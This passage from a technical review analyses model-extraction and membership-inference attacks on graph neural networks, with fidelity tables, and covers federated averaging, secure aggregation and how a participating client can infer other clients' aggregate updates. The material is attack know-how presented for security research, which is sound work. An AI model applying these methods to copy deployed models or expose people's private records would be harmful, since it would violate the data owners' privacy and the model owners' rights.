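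| Setting | What the attacker has | What replaces the missing part | Fidelity: Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Features of the queried nodes and the edges around them | Neighbours' features estimated from known nodes | 89.6% | 84.8% | 89.0% |
| 1 | Features of the queried nodes | Edges learned from the features | 82.5% | 75.4% | 85.7% |
| 2 | All edges, no features | A unique identifier for each node | 80.9% | 60.2% | 72.8% |
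| 3 | Shadow graph only | The shadow graph replaces the target's graph | 79.0% | 71.4% | 81.8% |
| 4 | Shadow graph and the knowledge in setting 0 | As in setting 0 | 79.0% | 73.6% | 83.7% |
| 5 | Shadow graph and the knowledge in setting 1 | As in setting 1 | 80.7% | 72.7% | 81.8% |
| 6 | Shadow graph and all edges | As in setting 2, combined with a model of the shadow graph | 79.1% | 73.1% | 81.3% |

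The 84% to 89% fidelity that Wu and colleagues give as their main result comes from setting 0. In the other six settings, fidelity was between 60% and 86%.

In setting 0, the attacker estimates the features of an unqueried neighbour $v$ from the queried nodes one and two steps away from it:

$$x'_v = \alpha\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{x_j}{D_j} + (1 - \alpha)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{x_k}{D_k}$$

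The first sum covers the $n$ known nodes one step away and the second covers the $m$ known nodes two steps away. $D$ is each node's number of links, so a node with many links counts for less, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two groups. Suppose a node has two known direct neighbours and one known node two steps away. A word occurs in one of the neighbours, which has two links, and in the node two steps away, which has five. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the estimate for that word is 0.8 × (0.5 + 0)/2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24. These estimates added only one to three percentage points of fidelity, and a surrogate without them already reached 86.9% on Cora.

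In setting 1, the attacker uses an existing method that searches for edges that let a GNN classify the known nodes well. These learned edges mattered more than the invented features. A plain neural network trained on the same features without any edges had a fidelity of 59.0% on Cora, compared with 82.5% for the surrogate with learned edges. On PubMed, the gain was smaller, from 76.1% to 85.7%.

Setting 2 gives each node a list of zeros with a single 1 in its own position. The surrogate can learn where a node sits in the graph, but nothing about its features. On CiteSeer and PubMed, this surrogate did worse than the plain neural network that had features but no edges. It also has no input slot for new nodes, so it can only classify nodes in the graph it trained on.

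Setting 3 is a useful baseline because the attacker never queries the target model. The surrogate trains on the shadow graph's own labels, so its agreement with the target comes entirely from learning a similar task. Setting 4 adds answers for about 10% of the target's nodes, which raised fidelity by two percentage points on CiteSeer and PubMed and left it unchanged on Cora. A fidelity of 80% on these graphs is therefore weak evidence that an attacker has extracted anything. The comparison does not extend directly to settings 0 to 2, which used target models trained on the whole graph.

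All these target models were transductive, so the attacker had to query nodes already in the owner's graph. *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* studies services that accept new nodes, which lets attackers submit their own graph from the same field. If attackers have features but no edges, they first link nodes with similar features, then refine those links while training. The study covers services that return prediction vectors, node embeddings, or two-dimensional projections of the embeddings.

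### Choosing queries and inventing them

An attacker who pays for every query should avoid asking about nodes whose answers the surrogate can already predict. *CEGA* (2025) selects nodes in rounds, using their centrality and the entropy of their predictions. A central node has a prominent position in the graph, so its answer is more likely to be informative about other nodes. Entropy measures uncertainty. A two-class prediction of 0.5 and 0.5 has the highest possible entropy, while 0.99 and 0.01 has almost none. CEGA does not invent features or edges because it assumes the attacker already has a graph to choose nodes from.

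Zhao and colleagues report that CEGA reached 93.4% fidelity with 300 queries, or 20 per class, on a 15-class graph of computer science co-authors. It outperformed random selection and two earlier selection methods.

Data-free extraction does not require a real graph. The attacker trains a generator, a model that produces artificial features and edges, and submits the resulting graphs to the target model. The surrogate trains on the target's answers while the generator keeps producing new queries. Zhao and colleagues tested three versions. The first trains the surrogate on prediction vectors, and the second uses only labels. The third also uses labels, but trains two surrogates and penalises disagreement between them.

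The original study of data-free extraction reported 73.7% fidelity on Cora for a baseline that used random graphs. Zhao and colleagues obtained between 90% and 97% with the three versions of their attack at their largest budget. For two of the versions, the most comparable published figures were about 93%, from experiments that used a real graph. The evidence that an attacker can do this well without any data therefore comes mainly from the newer results.

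### Testing the attacks under the same conditions

The studies so far used different graphs, budgets and assumptions about the attacker. Zhao and colleagues built GraphIP-Bench to compare attacks under one protocol. It includes twelve attacks: settings 0 to 5 from Wu and colleagues, the attack by DeFazio and Ramesh, CEGA, the three data-free versions and Realistic, which trains a separate model to predict missing edges. Its ten graphs range from Cora to OGBN-Arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 nodes. In each graph, the training, validation, test and query nodes do not overlap.

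By default, the target model and the surrogate are both small GCNs with 16 hidden units. Zhao and colleagues ran each attack at budgets of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00, with three random seeds, which fix random choices such as the starting weights. They repeated this for attackers who had features and edges, only features, only edges, or no real data.

The budgets do not convert reliably into numbers of queries. On Computers, a graph of products that customers buy together, a budget of 1.00 meant 13,752 queries, one for each node. But elsewhere Zhao and colleagues define the budget as a fraction of the test set, which would mean far fewer queries.

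The next table shows fidelity on Cora for an attacker with both features and edges.

| Attack | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 5 of Wu and colleagues | 75.8% | 82.1% | 88.3% | 92.8% | 92.5% |
| CEGA | 78.4% | 86.5% | 91.5% | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| Realistic | 62.0% | 68.1% | 78.6% | 83.7% | 88.5% |
| DeFazio and Ramesh | 67.6% | 68.8% | 67.4% | 69.0% | 68.2% |
| Data-free, labels only | 79.9% | 84.1% | 88.5% | 93.1% | 96.8% |

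Most attacks gained little after a budget of 0.25 or 0.50. CEGA's careful selection helped most at small budgets, and by 0.50 a simpler attack performed as well. The attack by DeFazio and Ramesh did not improve with more queries and stayed below the roughly 80% they reported.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the strongest attacks exceed 90% fidelity on most of the ten graphs at medium budgets. The table below gives the best result for seven of these graphs at a budget of 0.25. Homophily here is the share of edges that join nodes with the same label.

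| Graph | Classes | Homophily | Target accuracy | Best attack with real data | Best data-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo (products) | 8 | 0.83 | 90% | 96.5% | 91.8% |
| Cora (citations) | 7 | 0.81 | 79% | 91.5% | 89.2% |
| PubMed (citations) | 3 | 0.80 | 78% | 92.6% | 94.8% |
| Computers (products) | 10 | 0.78 | 45% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| OGBN-Arxiv (citations) | 40 | 0.70 | 38% | 81.7% | 81.0% |
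| AmazonRatings (products) | 5 | 0.45 | 42% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| RomanEmpire (Wikipedia text) | 18 | 0.29 | 43% | 77.0% | 80.8% |

On OGBN-Arxiv, the strongest attacks reached about 75% to 82%. On RomanEmpire, the best attack with real data reached 77%. Four of the seven target models were right less than half the time, so high fidelity to them may not be very useful. For example, the AmazonRatings surrogate closely copies a model that gets 58% of its answers wrong. Weak models can also be easy to copy if they give most nodes the same few labels.

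Surprisingly, the two best attacks were data-free, averaging 89.8% and 87.7% over all budgets and the seven graphs with high homophily. The best attack with real data averaged 83.9%. Part of this lead may come from the experimental design, because Zhao and colleagues mention that data-free surrogates can train on the same generated queries at every budget. The version that used only labels was also unreliable, reaching 96.8% on Cora but averaging 13.8% on Photo at the same budget.

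Most of the attacks need very little computing. On one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, at the largest budget, the attacks based on Wu and colleagues took between 40 seconds and six and a half minutes on the seven graphs. CEGA took one to three and a half minutes, the data-free attacks took about as long, and the attack by DeFazio and Ramesh took two to thirteen minutes. Realistic needed an hour and a half on Cora and more than 16 hours on a graph of physics co-authors, because it also trains the edge model. On Cora, it still produced a less faithful copy than CEGA did in about a minute. If the owner of a real service limits the rate of queries, an attacker might have to wait much longer for the answers.

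### Why the results on Computers vary so much

Repeated runs on Computers gave very different results. At a budget of 0.25, CEGA averaged 43% fidelity with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, and Realistic averaged 68% with a standard deviation of 45 points. With three runs, two results above 90% and one below 20% would produce figures like Realistic's.

Zhao and colleagues attribute CEGA's instability to the graph's many links (36.8 per node on average), which they think disrupt a method that selects central nodes. But Photo has almost as many (32.1), and CEGA averaged 91% there with a standard deviation of 7 points.

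The target models are a more likely cause. On the Computers graph, the default GCN had an average accuracy of 45%, with a standard deviation of 22 points between seeds. The attackers were therefore copying a very different model with each seed, and some were probably close to useless. A wider GCN with 128 hidden units reached 75% and varied by less than one point.

The results for Realistic support this explanation. When the attacker had only features, its average fidelity on Computers was between 68% and 81%, but its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the ten classes, was below 6%. A model that gives every node the same label can have a macro F1 of at most 10%. The surrogates seem to have given almost every node the same label, and they could agree with the target models so often only if the target models did much the same.

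Some surrogates failed in training. The data-free attack with labels had the same average fidelity, 28.4%, at four different budgets because all three surrogates predicted a single class each time. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the attack with ten seeds, the average rose to between 44% and 51%, but three to six of the ten surrogates still predicted only one class. An attacker could discard these surrogates and train again on the recorded answers, so averages over seeds may understate what a persistent attacker can achieve.

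### Homophily, class count and architecture

Researchers have made opposite arguments about how homophily affects extraction. DeFazio and Ramesh argue that it makes extraction harder for an attacker inside a social network. If a few disguised accounts sit among many similar neighbours, the neighbours' messages outweigh the attacker's changes and the model keeps returning the same label. Zhao and colleagues argue that homophily makes extraction easier, because the attacker can learn how the model treats a neighbourhood from only a few queries. Both can be right, since the first argument concerns changes to a small part of a graph and the second concerns queries spread across it.

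The benchmark does not isolate the effect of homophily. RomanEmpire has the lowest homophily and low fidelity, but AmazonRatings has the second lowest homophily and one of the highest fidelities. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AmazonRatings is easier because its labels are ratings from 1 to 5, so neighbours with different labels may still be similar. The number of classes is another possible explanation, since OGBN-Arxiv has 40 and RomanEmpire has 18, more than any of the other graphs.

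Class count also fits the failures of the attack by DeFazio and Ramesh better than homophily does. At a budget of 0.25, the attack's fidelity was 22% on RomanEmpire, 26% on OGBN-Arxiv and close to 70% on AmazonRatings. Zhao and colleagues attribute the RomanEmpire result to a hidden assumption of homophily, but homophily is higher on OGBN-Arxiv (0.70) than on AmazonRatings (0.45). The original attack disguises its region as one class at a time, so it has more to cover when there are many classes.

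Architecture has a large effect on the results for these two graphs. Zhao and colleagues ran the attack from setting 0 at a budget of 0.25, using every pairing of three architectures for the target model and the surrogate.

| Graph and target model | GCN surrogate | GAT surrogate | GraphSAGE surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGBN-Arxiv, GCN | 83.1% | 62.4% | 63.0% |
| OGBN-Arxiv, GAT | 44.9% | 80.7% | 90.9% |
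| OGBN-Arxiv, GraphSAGE | 41.9% | 71.4% | 90.3% |
| RomanEmpire, GCN | 63.1% | 74.4% | 82.7% |
| RomanEmpire, GAT | 53.9% | 76.7% | 78.3% |
| RomanEmpire, GraphSAGE | 38.5% | 47.9% | 92.3% |

RomanEmpire looks hard to copy when both models are GCNs, but a GraphSAGE surrogate copies a GraphSAGE target with 92.3% fidelity. GraphSAGE probably benefits from keeping a node's own representation separate, because most of the node's neighbours have different labels. Low homophily may therefore hinder particular designs more than it hinders extraction in general. The GCN result in this test is well below the 77.0% the same attack achieved in the main comparison, so the two experiments must have differed in some way.

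Fidelity can drop sharply when the surrogate and the target have different designs. Copying a GraphSAGE model with a GCN gave only about 40% fidelity on both graphs, but on Cora the worst mismatch still gave 83.3%. A mismatch can also help. A GraphSAGE surrogate copied the RomanEmpire GCN better than another GCN did.

An attacker who does not know the target's design can avoid much of this problem. They can train one surrogate of each candidate design on the same subset of the recorded answers, then keep the one that best predicts the rest. This takes more computing but no extra queries.

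### When features or edges are missing

Zhao and colleagues report that removing either the real features or the real edges hardly affects the strong attacks. They attribute this to the target model's answers affecting the surrogate more than either input does. Removing both greatly weakened several attacks. On Cora, the attack from setting 5 fell from 88% to 20% at a budget of 0.25, which is close to guessing among seven classes. CEGA and the data-free attacks stayed at about the same level.

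The results for a single missing input conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, who measured a fidelity on CiteSeer of 84.8% with features and local edges but 60.2% with edges alone. Some of the benchmark's results suggest that its restrictions on the attacker's inputs did not always take effect. The attack from setting 1 uses features by definition, yet its fidelity on Cora was the same, to within 0.1 points, whether the attacker had only real features or only real edges. Without real data, the attacks that had collapsed on Cora lost almost no fidelity on OGBN-Arxiv, AmazonRatings and RomanEmpire.

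Invented inputs are unlikely to be useless on Cora and as good as real ones on three more varied graphs. A more plausible explanation is that some attacks still received real inputs. The earlier results are a better guide to how much missing features weaken an attack, although they cover only three citation graphs and one type of GNN.

### Links, whole graphs and foundation models

The same attacks work on other tasks. On Cora, Zhao and colleagues used them to copy a model that predicts whether two nodes are linked, and eight of the eleven attacks had a fidelity between 93% and 98%. High fidelity is easier to reach here because there are only two possible answers. About 29% of the test pairs were linked, so a surrogate that always answered "no link" would agree with an accurate target model about 71% of the time. The weakest attack had a fidelity of 73%, barely above that baseline.

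The whole-graph experiments used two protein datasets. On PROTEINS, where the target model was 67.5% accurate, five of the six attacks had a fidelity above 90%. On ENZYMES, fidelity ranged from 29% to 93%, but the target model was only 25% accurate.

*A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) extends extraction to much larger models. Developers train a graph foundation model on both graphs and text so that it can classify nodes in new graphs from a written description of each class. The attacker trains an encoder to reproduce the embeddings the target model returns, rather than its class probabilities. The copied encoder still works with the original text encoder, so the attacker can apply it to graphs and classes that were not in the queries.

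## What federated training protects, and why the finished model still leaks

Federated learning changes only how a model is trained, while both attacks use the finished model's answers. Suppose three banks want to detect fraud. Each has a graph of its own customers, with an edge for every payment between two of them. The banks may not share these records, so each keeps its own graph and they train one GNN together. A payment between customers of different banks is a cross-client edge, a link between nodes held by different clients (here, the banks). Basic federated training leaves these edges out.

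### A round of federated averaging

The standard training method is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Ai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Graph Unlearning*, describe one round for clients that hold subgraphs:

1. The server sends the current weights of the global model to every client.
2. Each client trains the model on its own subgraph, usually for several steps.
3. Each client sends its new weights to the server, along with the number of nodes it trained on.
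4. The server averages the weights, counting each client in proportion to its number of nodes. The result is the new global model.

The clients repeat this until the model stops improving. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Federated Unlearning for Privacy Preservation*, used 30 rounds with ten clients. In larger systems the server picks only some clients for each round. Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *The Federation Strikes Back*, give typical numbers of hundreds or thousands for phones and other small devices, and five to ten for organisations such as hospitals.

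The table shows what each party sees. Secure aggregation is a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates.

| Party | Without secure aggregation | With secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Its own graph, and the global model in every round | The same |
| Server | Each client's update in every round, and the global model | The sum of the updates, and the global model |
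| Outsider | The finished model's answers | The same |

The features, labels and edges never leave the client, so a break-in at the server does not expose the graphs themselves. But every client receives a copy of the global model, and if the clients offer it as a service, outsiders receive its predictions.

### What secure aggregation hides

A single client's update can reveal a lot about that client's data, which is why many systems add secure aggregation. A common version uses random masks. Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 2, 5 and 8. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. A and B agree on 40, A and C on 70, and B and C on 10:

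- A sends 2 + 40 + 70 = 112.
- B sends 5 − 40 + 10 = −25.
- C sends 8 − 70 − 10 = −72.

The server adds these up and gets 15, the correct total, because every mask cancels, but it cannot work out the separate updates. Real protocols mask every number in the update, and for a weighted average each client first multiplies its update by the number of nodes it holds. With only two clients, the masks would not hide their updates from each other, because each could subtract its own update from the total.

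*Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) tested secure aggregation with image classifiers trained on small photographs from CIFAR-10. The attacker intercepted a client's local model and guessed which images it had been trained on. In one setting, 70.4% of the images the attacker flagged were in the client's training data. With secure aggregation, the attacker saw only masked weights, and the figure fell to 49.8%, about what guessing would give. But the attacker never queried the global model, which secure aggregation leaves unchanged. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) likewise notes that its protocol hides the messages between institutions but does not limit what the published result reveals about a donor.

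Secure aggregation can also hide which client a record came from. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) considers pharmaceutical companies that train a shared model. One company could still use membership inference to learn that another had trained on a certain sample, but it could not tell which company, as long as every company takes part in every round. If a company sits out a round, that round's total lacks its update, and comparing totals from different rounds can reveal part of its contribution. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes attacks that use totals from many rounds in this way to partly separate the clients' contributions.

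The protection from secure aggregation also depends on an honest server. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows that a malicious server can get around secure aggregation by sending different versions of the model to different clients. The attacks work regardless of how many clients take part, even if the cryptography is perfect.

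### When federated and central training give the same model

Let client *i* have $n_i$ labelled nodes, out of $n$ in total, and let $L_i(w)$ be the average loss on those nodes when the model has weights $w$. The average loss over all the clients' nodes is

$$L(w) = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n} L_i(w)$$

Messages in a GNN travel only along edges, so if we combine the subgraphs without adding edges between them, every node gets the same prediction as it did in its own subgraph. $L(w)$ is therefore the loss a central trainer would calculate on the combined graph without its cross-client edges.

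Suppose that in each round every client takes a single gradient step, using all its labelled nodes and a learning rate η. Client *i* then sends back $w_i = w - \eta \nabla L_i(w)$, and the server's average is

$$\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n} w_i = w - \eta \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n} \nabla L_i(w) = w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

The last step holds because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The result is exactly one step of central training. If federated and central training start from the same weights, they have the same weights after every round and produce the same finished model, apart from rounding errors.

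This is easy to check with a model that has a single weight $w$. The model averages each node's feature with those of its neighbours, then multiplies the average $s$ by $w$ to predict a number. If the correct number is $y$ and the loss is ½(ws − y)², the gradient is (ws − y)s. Client A holds two linked nodes, *p* and *q*, and client B holds one node, *r*. Training starts at $w = 1$.

| Node | Client | Feature | Correct value *y* | Average *s* | Gradient |
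|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | A | 1 | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| *q* | A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| *r* | B | 5 | 6 | 5 | −5 |

A's average gradient is −2 and B's is −5. With a learning rate of 0.05, A moves the weight from 1 to 1.1 and B moves it to 1.25. The server counts A twice because A has two nodes, and gets (2 × 1.1 + 1.25)/3 = 1.15. A central trainer with all three nodes gets an average gradient of (−4 + 0 − 5)/3 = −3 and moves the weight to 1 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.15. Secure aggregation would hide the clients' separate totals, −4 and −5, but release their sum, −9, so the new weight would still be 1.15.

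An attacker who queries this federated model gets the same answers the central model would give, so every attack that relies on those answers works equally well against both. This includes extraction, because none of its steps depends on where the model was trained.

The equivalence holds only if every client takes part in every round, any random elements of training (such as dropout) match, and the server weights each client's gradient by its number of labelled nodes. *Who Owns This Sample* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scheme, in which clients upload gradients and the server averages them and takes one step. The server also applies momentum and weight decay, which a central trainer could apply to the pooled gradient in the same way. However, it gives every client equal weight. If one client has 900 labelled nodes and another has 100, the result matches central training with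 each of the smaller client's nodes weighted nine times as heavily as each of the larger client's. This could make the model memorise the smaller client's nodes more.

Keeping the graphs local therefore cannot guarantee any limit on what the model's answers reveal, because one ordinary form of federated training produces the same model as central training. A guarantee would need a method that limits each record's influence on the final model, such as differential privacy. Most real systems depart from the conditions above, so a federated model can leak more or less than a central one.

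### What can change the leakage

Clients usually take several steps in each round to save communication, so their models drift apart before the server averages them. In the example, client A's loss is lowest at a weight of 1.5 and client B's at 1.2. If each trains to its own minimum, the weighted average is 1.4, whereas the pooled loss is lowest at about 1.27. The averaged model fits *p* more closely than the pooled model, but fits *q* and *r* less closely. An attack that looks for small errors would therefore work better on *p* and worse on the other two.

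Taking several steps also exposes fewer intermediate states of the model to the server, which Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues count as a privacy benefit. This is privacy from the server only, since an outsider who queries the finished model never sees those states.

The drift is larger when the clients' data differ. Researchers often simulate clients by splitting one graph with METIS, an algorithm that looks for parts with few edges between them. Li and colleagues point out that this tends to group nodes of the same class, so each client has a different mix of classes. Differences between the people inside and outside the federation matter too. If only city hospitals take part, an attacker may be able to identify members by recognising city patients, as in the single-hospital example of Humphries and colleagues. Central training on the same hospitals' data would have the same problem.

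Leaving out cross-client edges gives them some protection, because the weights cannot reflect a link that no client used. Central training without those edges would protect them equally well. Leaving them out also changes the model. If *p* and *r* were linked in the example and a central trainer used that edge, the averages for *p*, *q* and *r* would be 3, 2 and 3. The average gradient would be −4, and the first step would move the weight to 1.2 instead of 1.15.

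Missing edges could increase or reduce membership leakage for nodes. A node that loses its cross-client edges has fewer neighbours, and He and colleagues found nodes with few neighbours easier to identify. The edges in the query also matter. If a client answers queries from its own stored subgraph, and that subgraph has not changed since training, each member's neighbourhood is the same as in training. In Khosla's experiments, such queries usually gave the attacker the highest membership advantage, and adding the missing edges often lowered it. A service that restores the cross-client edges after training might therefore leak less.

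A client's stored subgraph creates a separate risk. Even if the client keeps its graph private throughout training, the influence attack by Wu, Long and colleagues can still expose its links afterwards.

A federated model also learns from more data than a model that a client trains alone, so it usually retains less trace of each node. In Khosla's experiments, the attacker's advantage with the original edges was almost always lower for models trained on 50% of a graph than on 10%. This benefit comes from the amount of data rather than from keeping the data apart, since a central model trained on all the clients' data would share it.

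### Membership inference against finished federated models

*A Federated Parameter Aggregation Method for Node Classification Tasks* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared attacks on federated GNNs with attacks on GNNs that clients trained separately. Its method, FLGNN, trains a three-layer GAT and averages the clients' weights after every second pass of local training. The table shows FLGNN's accuracy with two clients that had no nodes or edges in common.

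| Graph and client | Trained alone | Federated | Trained on pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, A | 75.9% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| Cora, B | 71.4% | 76.8% | 75.1% |
| CiteSeer, A | 55.2% | 60.1% | 61.2% |
| CiteSeer, B | 58.7% | 63.5% | 64.4% |

The federated models were about four to five points more accurate than those trained alone, and within two points of those trained on pooled data. We would expect this if federated training approximates central training.

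Song and colleagues then ran two kinds of membership inference, a black-box attack by an outsider and a white-box attack by a member of the federation. Both attackers flag as members the nodes the model is most confident about. The measure of success, inference advantage, equals membership advantage when members and non-members are equally common. In most cases both attackers did worse against the federated model than against a model a client had trained alone.

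Song and colleagues attribute this to the data staying local and the shared weights having little connection to the features of particular nodes. That cannot explain the outsider's results, because a client that trains alone shares no weights at all, and the outsider sees only answers in both cases. The larger amount of training data is a more likely reason. An attack on the model trained on pooled data would have tested this, but Song and colleagues used that model only to compare accuracy. Their result suggests that a client's nodes may be safer from outsiders in a federated model than in a small model the client trains alone, but it does not show that federated training leaks less than central training on the same data.

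Song and colleagues also added random noise to the weights that clients shared. More noise gave better protection against attackers who could see the weights, but it lowered accuracy, and with too much noise the federated model could do worse than one trained alone. The noise did not help against outsiders, probably because it did not change the model's answers in a way that made members and non-members harder to tell apart. Song and colleagues say it failed because outsiders never see the weights, but noise that lowers a model's accuracy must also change its answers.

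Ma and colleagues provide indirect evidence about what a finished model retains after a client leaves. They trained a two-layer GCN with ten clients, then tried several ways of removing one client's influence. To check the result, they flagged a node as a member if its loss was below a threshold set on the original model. An outsider could calculate the same loss from the node's prediction vector and true label. The table shows the share of the departed client's nodes that the test still flagged.

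| Graph | Further training with added noise | Retraining from scratch without the client |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 87.0% | 3.7% |
| CiteSeer | 88.9% | 0.0% |
| PubMed | 7.1% | 0.5% |
| Tolokers (crowdsourcing workers) | 1.9% | 2.9% |

On Cora and CiteSeer, the client's data seem to have left a clear trace that further training with noise did not remove. A loss of accuracy is unlikely to explain the large difference on Cora, because the two models had similar accuracy (72.4% and 68.7%). The difference was small on PubMed and slightly reversed on Tolokers. These figures do not measure membership advantage, because Ma and colleagues report no false positive rate and set the threshold using artificial non-members.

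A weak attack can make a federated model look safer than it is. In tests by Li and colleagues, two attacks designed for centrally trained models had AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.58, while one designed for federated GNNs did much better.

The most detailed black-box test uses images. In *Res-MIA*, Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026) used FedAvg to train ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, with ten clients holding 5,000 images each. They attacked the finished model using 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Even a simple attack, which flagged the images the model was most confident about, found substantial leakage, with an AUC of 0.75.

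Their own attack blurs each image in five steps until little more than its average colour remains, and measures how far the model's confidence in its original prediction falls. They expect a larger fall for members, because the model may have memorised their fine details. This attack had an AUC of 0.88. It found 80% of the members at an FPR of 19%, while the simple attack needed an FPR of 38% to find as many. The AUC was between 0.86 and 0.89 for every client. The intermediate steps cancel out in the score, so an attacker needs only two queries per image, one sharp and one fully blurred.

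Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki compare different attacks on one federated model, so their results show that such a model can leak, but not whether a centrally trained model would leak more. The attack has no direct equivalent for graphs. The closest is the label-only attack by Conti and colleagues, which also tests how stable a prediction is.

### Copying a federated model

Ahamed, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack*, compared extraction from centrally trained and federated models, again using images. They trained each target model on half of the training images, either centrally or with FedAvg across five or ten clients. The attacker used images from the other half as queries and trained a surrogate on the target's outputs. The table shows fidelity after 25,000 queries for a small convolutional network (CNN)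 and a ResNet.

| Images and design | Central | 5 clients | 10 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 73.5% | 72.6% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CNN | 92.1% | 92.7% | 91.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), ResNet | 89.0% | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), CNN | 98.9% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), ResNet | 98.6% | 99.0% | 98.8% |

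Federated training changed fidelity by no more than about 1.5 percentage points, except with 5,000 queries, where the differences were larger but went in both directions. With that many queries, fidelity to the CIFAR-10 CNN fell from 61.6% with central training to 56.4% with ten clients, while fidelity to the Fashion-MNIST ResNet rose from 83.2% to 86.0%. These figures show no consistent difference, although Ahamed and colleagues describe federated models as particularly susceptible to extraction. The target models also differed in accuracy, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. For example, the CIFAR-10 ResNet was 76.2% accurate with central training and 82.4% with ten clients.

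The attacker's resources had a much larger effect. For the CIFAR-10 CNN trained by ten clients, increasing queries from 5,000 to 25,000 raised fidelity from 56.4% to 73.4%. For the ResNet trained by ten clients, starting from a surrogate pretrained on other images raised fidelity at 5,000 queries from 52.8% to 69.0%.

A search of preprints found no experiment that copies a federated GNN through queries alone. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) warns that federated graph learning creates new extraction risks but does not measure them. The gap may exist partly because of how researchers divide up the subject. *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats copying through queries as a problem for cloud services. For federated learning, it discusses what a server or client can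 learn from the updates and the shared model. A federated GNN that answers outsiders' queries belongs in both categories, so researchers in either area can easily overlook it.

The evidence for GNNs comes from attacks on centrally trained models and from the equivalence, under certain conditions, between federated and central training. Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who poses as an ordinary customer of the service and needs no access to the training process. When the conditions for equivalence hold, their attacks would work exactly as well on a federated model. If clients take several local steps or differ greatly from one another, fidelity could be higher or lower, and only a direct test would show by how much.

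Federated deployment could make it easier for an attacker to collect the model's answers, because every client has a copy of the global model and may offer its own service. If ten banks run the same model and each allows a customer 1,000 queries a day, an attacker with an account at every bank can collect 10,000 answers a day without exceeding any bank's limit.

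## What a participant in federated training can learn

The server sends a bank that joins a federation a complete copy of the global model in every round, so the bank does not need to extract it. The bank can study that copy on its own machines, where nobody limits or monitors its queries.

| | Outside customer | Client |
|---|---|---|
| Global model | Answers from the finished model | Every version, including the weights |
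| Queries | As many as the service allows | Unlimited and unseen |
| Known members | Usually none | Its own training nodes |
| Influence on training | None | One update in each round it joins |
| Other clients' updates | None | None, unless it intercepts them |

Comparing successive versions of the model also tells a client something about the others' updates. In the earlier example with a single weight, client A had two nodes and sent a weight of 1.1, client B had one node, and the server's average was 1.15. A can work out that B sent 3 × 1.15 − 2 × 1.1 = 1.25. In general, if an attacker with $n_a$ of the $n$ nodes sends weights $w_a$ and receives the average $W$, the weighted average of everyone else's weights is

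$$\frac{nW - n_a w_a}{n - n_a}$$

With ten clients, an attacker who is one of them can use its own update, the node counts and the global model to calculate the average of the other nine clients' updates, but cannot tell who sent what. Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because the attacker does not need to see any other client's individual update.

### Membership inference with a copy of the model

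Li and colleagues designed CC-MIA (cross-client membership inference attack) for a malicious client. The first of its two parts determines whether any client trained on a particular node. It follows the shadow-model attack, using a public graph of the same kind as the federation's (for Cora, usually DBLP, another citation graph). The attack classifier takes as input each node's representation after the first layer instead of its prediction vector. The malicious client can calculate this representation for the candidate node because it has the global model's weights.

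It is unclear whether the shadow nodes' representations come from the global model, as in the attack's formal definition, or from a separately trained GNN, as in the detailed procedure. The global model could not process every shadow graph directly, because the number of features per node differs between datasets, such as CiteSeer (3,703) and PubMed (500).

Li and colleagues split each graph among five clients and used 40% of the nodes for training. They compared CC-MIA with three earlier attacks. HP-MIA compares features extracted by the server's and the attacker's models. Another uses a generative network to produce extra training data for its classifier. The third, CS-MIA, tracks the model's confidence from round to round. The table shows the range of AUCs for GCNs across FedAvg and four other federated training methods.

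| Graph | HP-MIA and generative attack | CS-MIA | CC-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.50–0.56 | 0.58–0.75 | 0.82–0.84 |
| CiteSeer | 0.50–0.58 | 0.60–0.75 | 0.86–0.87 |
| PubMed | 0.50–0.56 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.65–0.72 |

Li and colleagues say that HP-MIA and the generative attack performed near chance because they were designed for centralized training. But the title of the generative attack's original paper mentions federated learning, and none of the three earlier attacks was built for GNNs. A fairer test would have included the shadow-model attacks of Olatunji and colleagues or He and colleagues. The largest improvement Li and colleagues report, 72%, compares CC-MIA's AUC of 0.86 on CiteSeer with HP-MIA's 0.50, but CS-MIA reached 0.60 in the same test.

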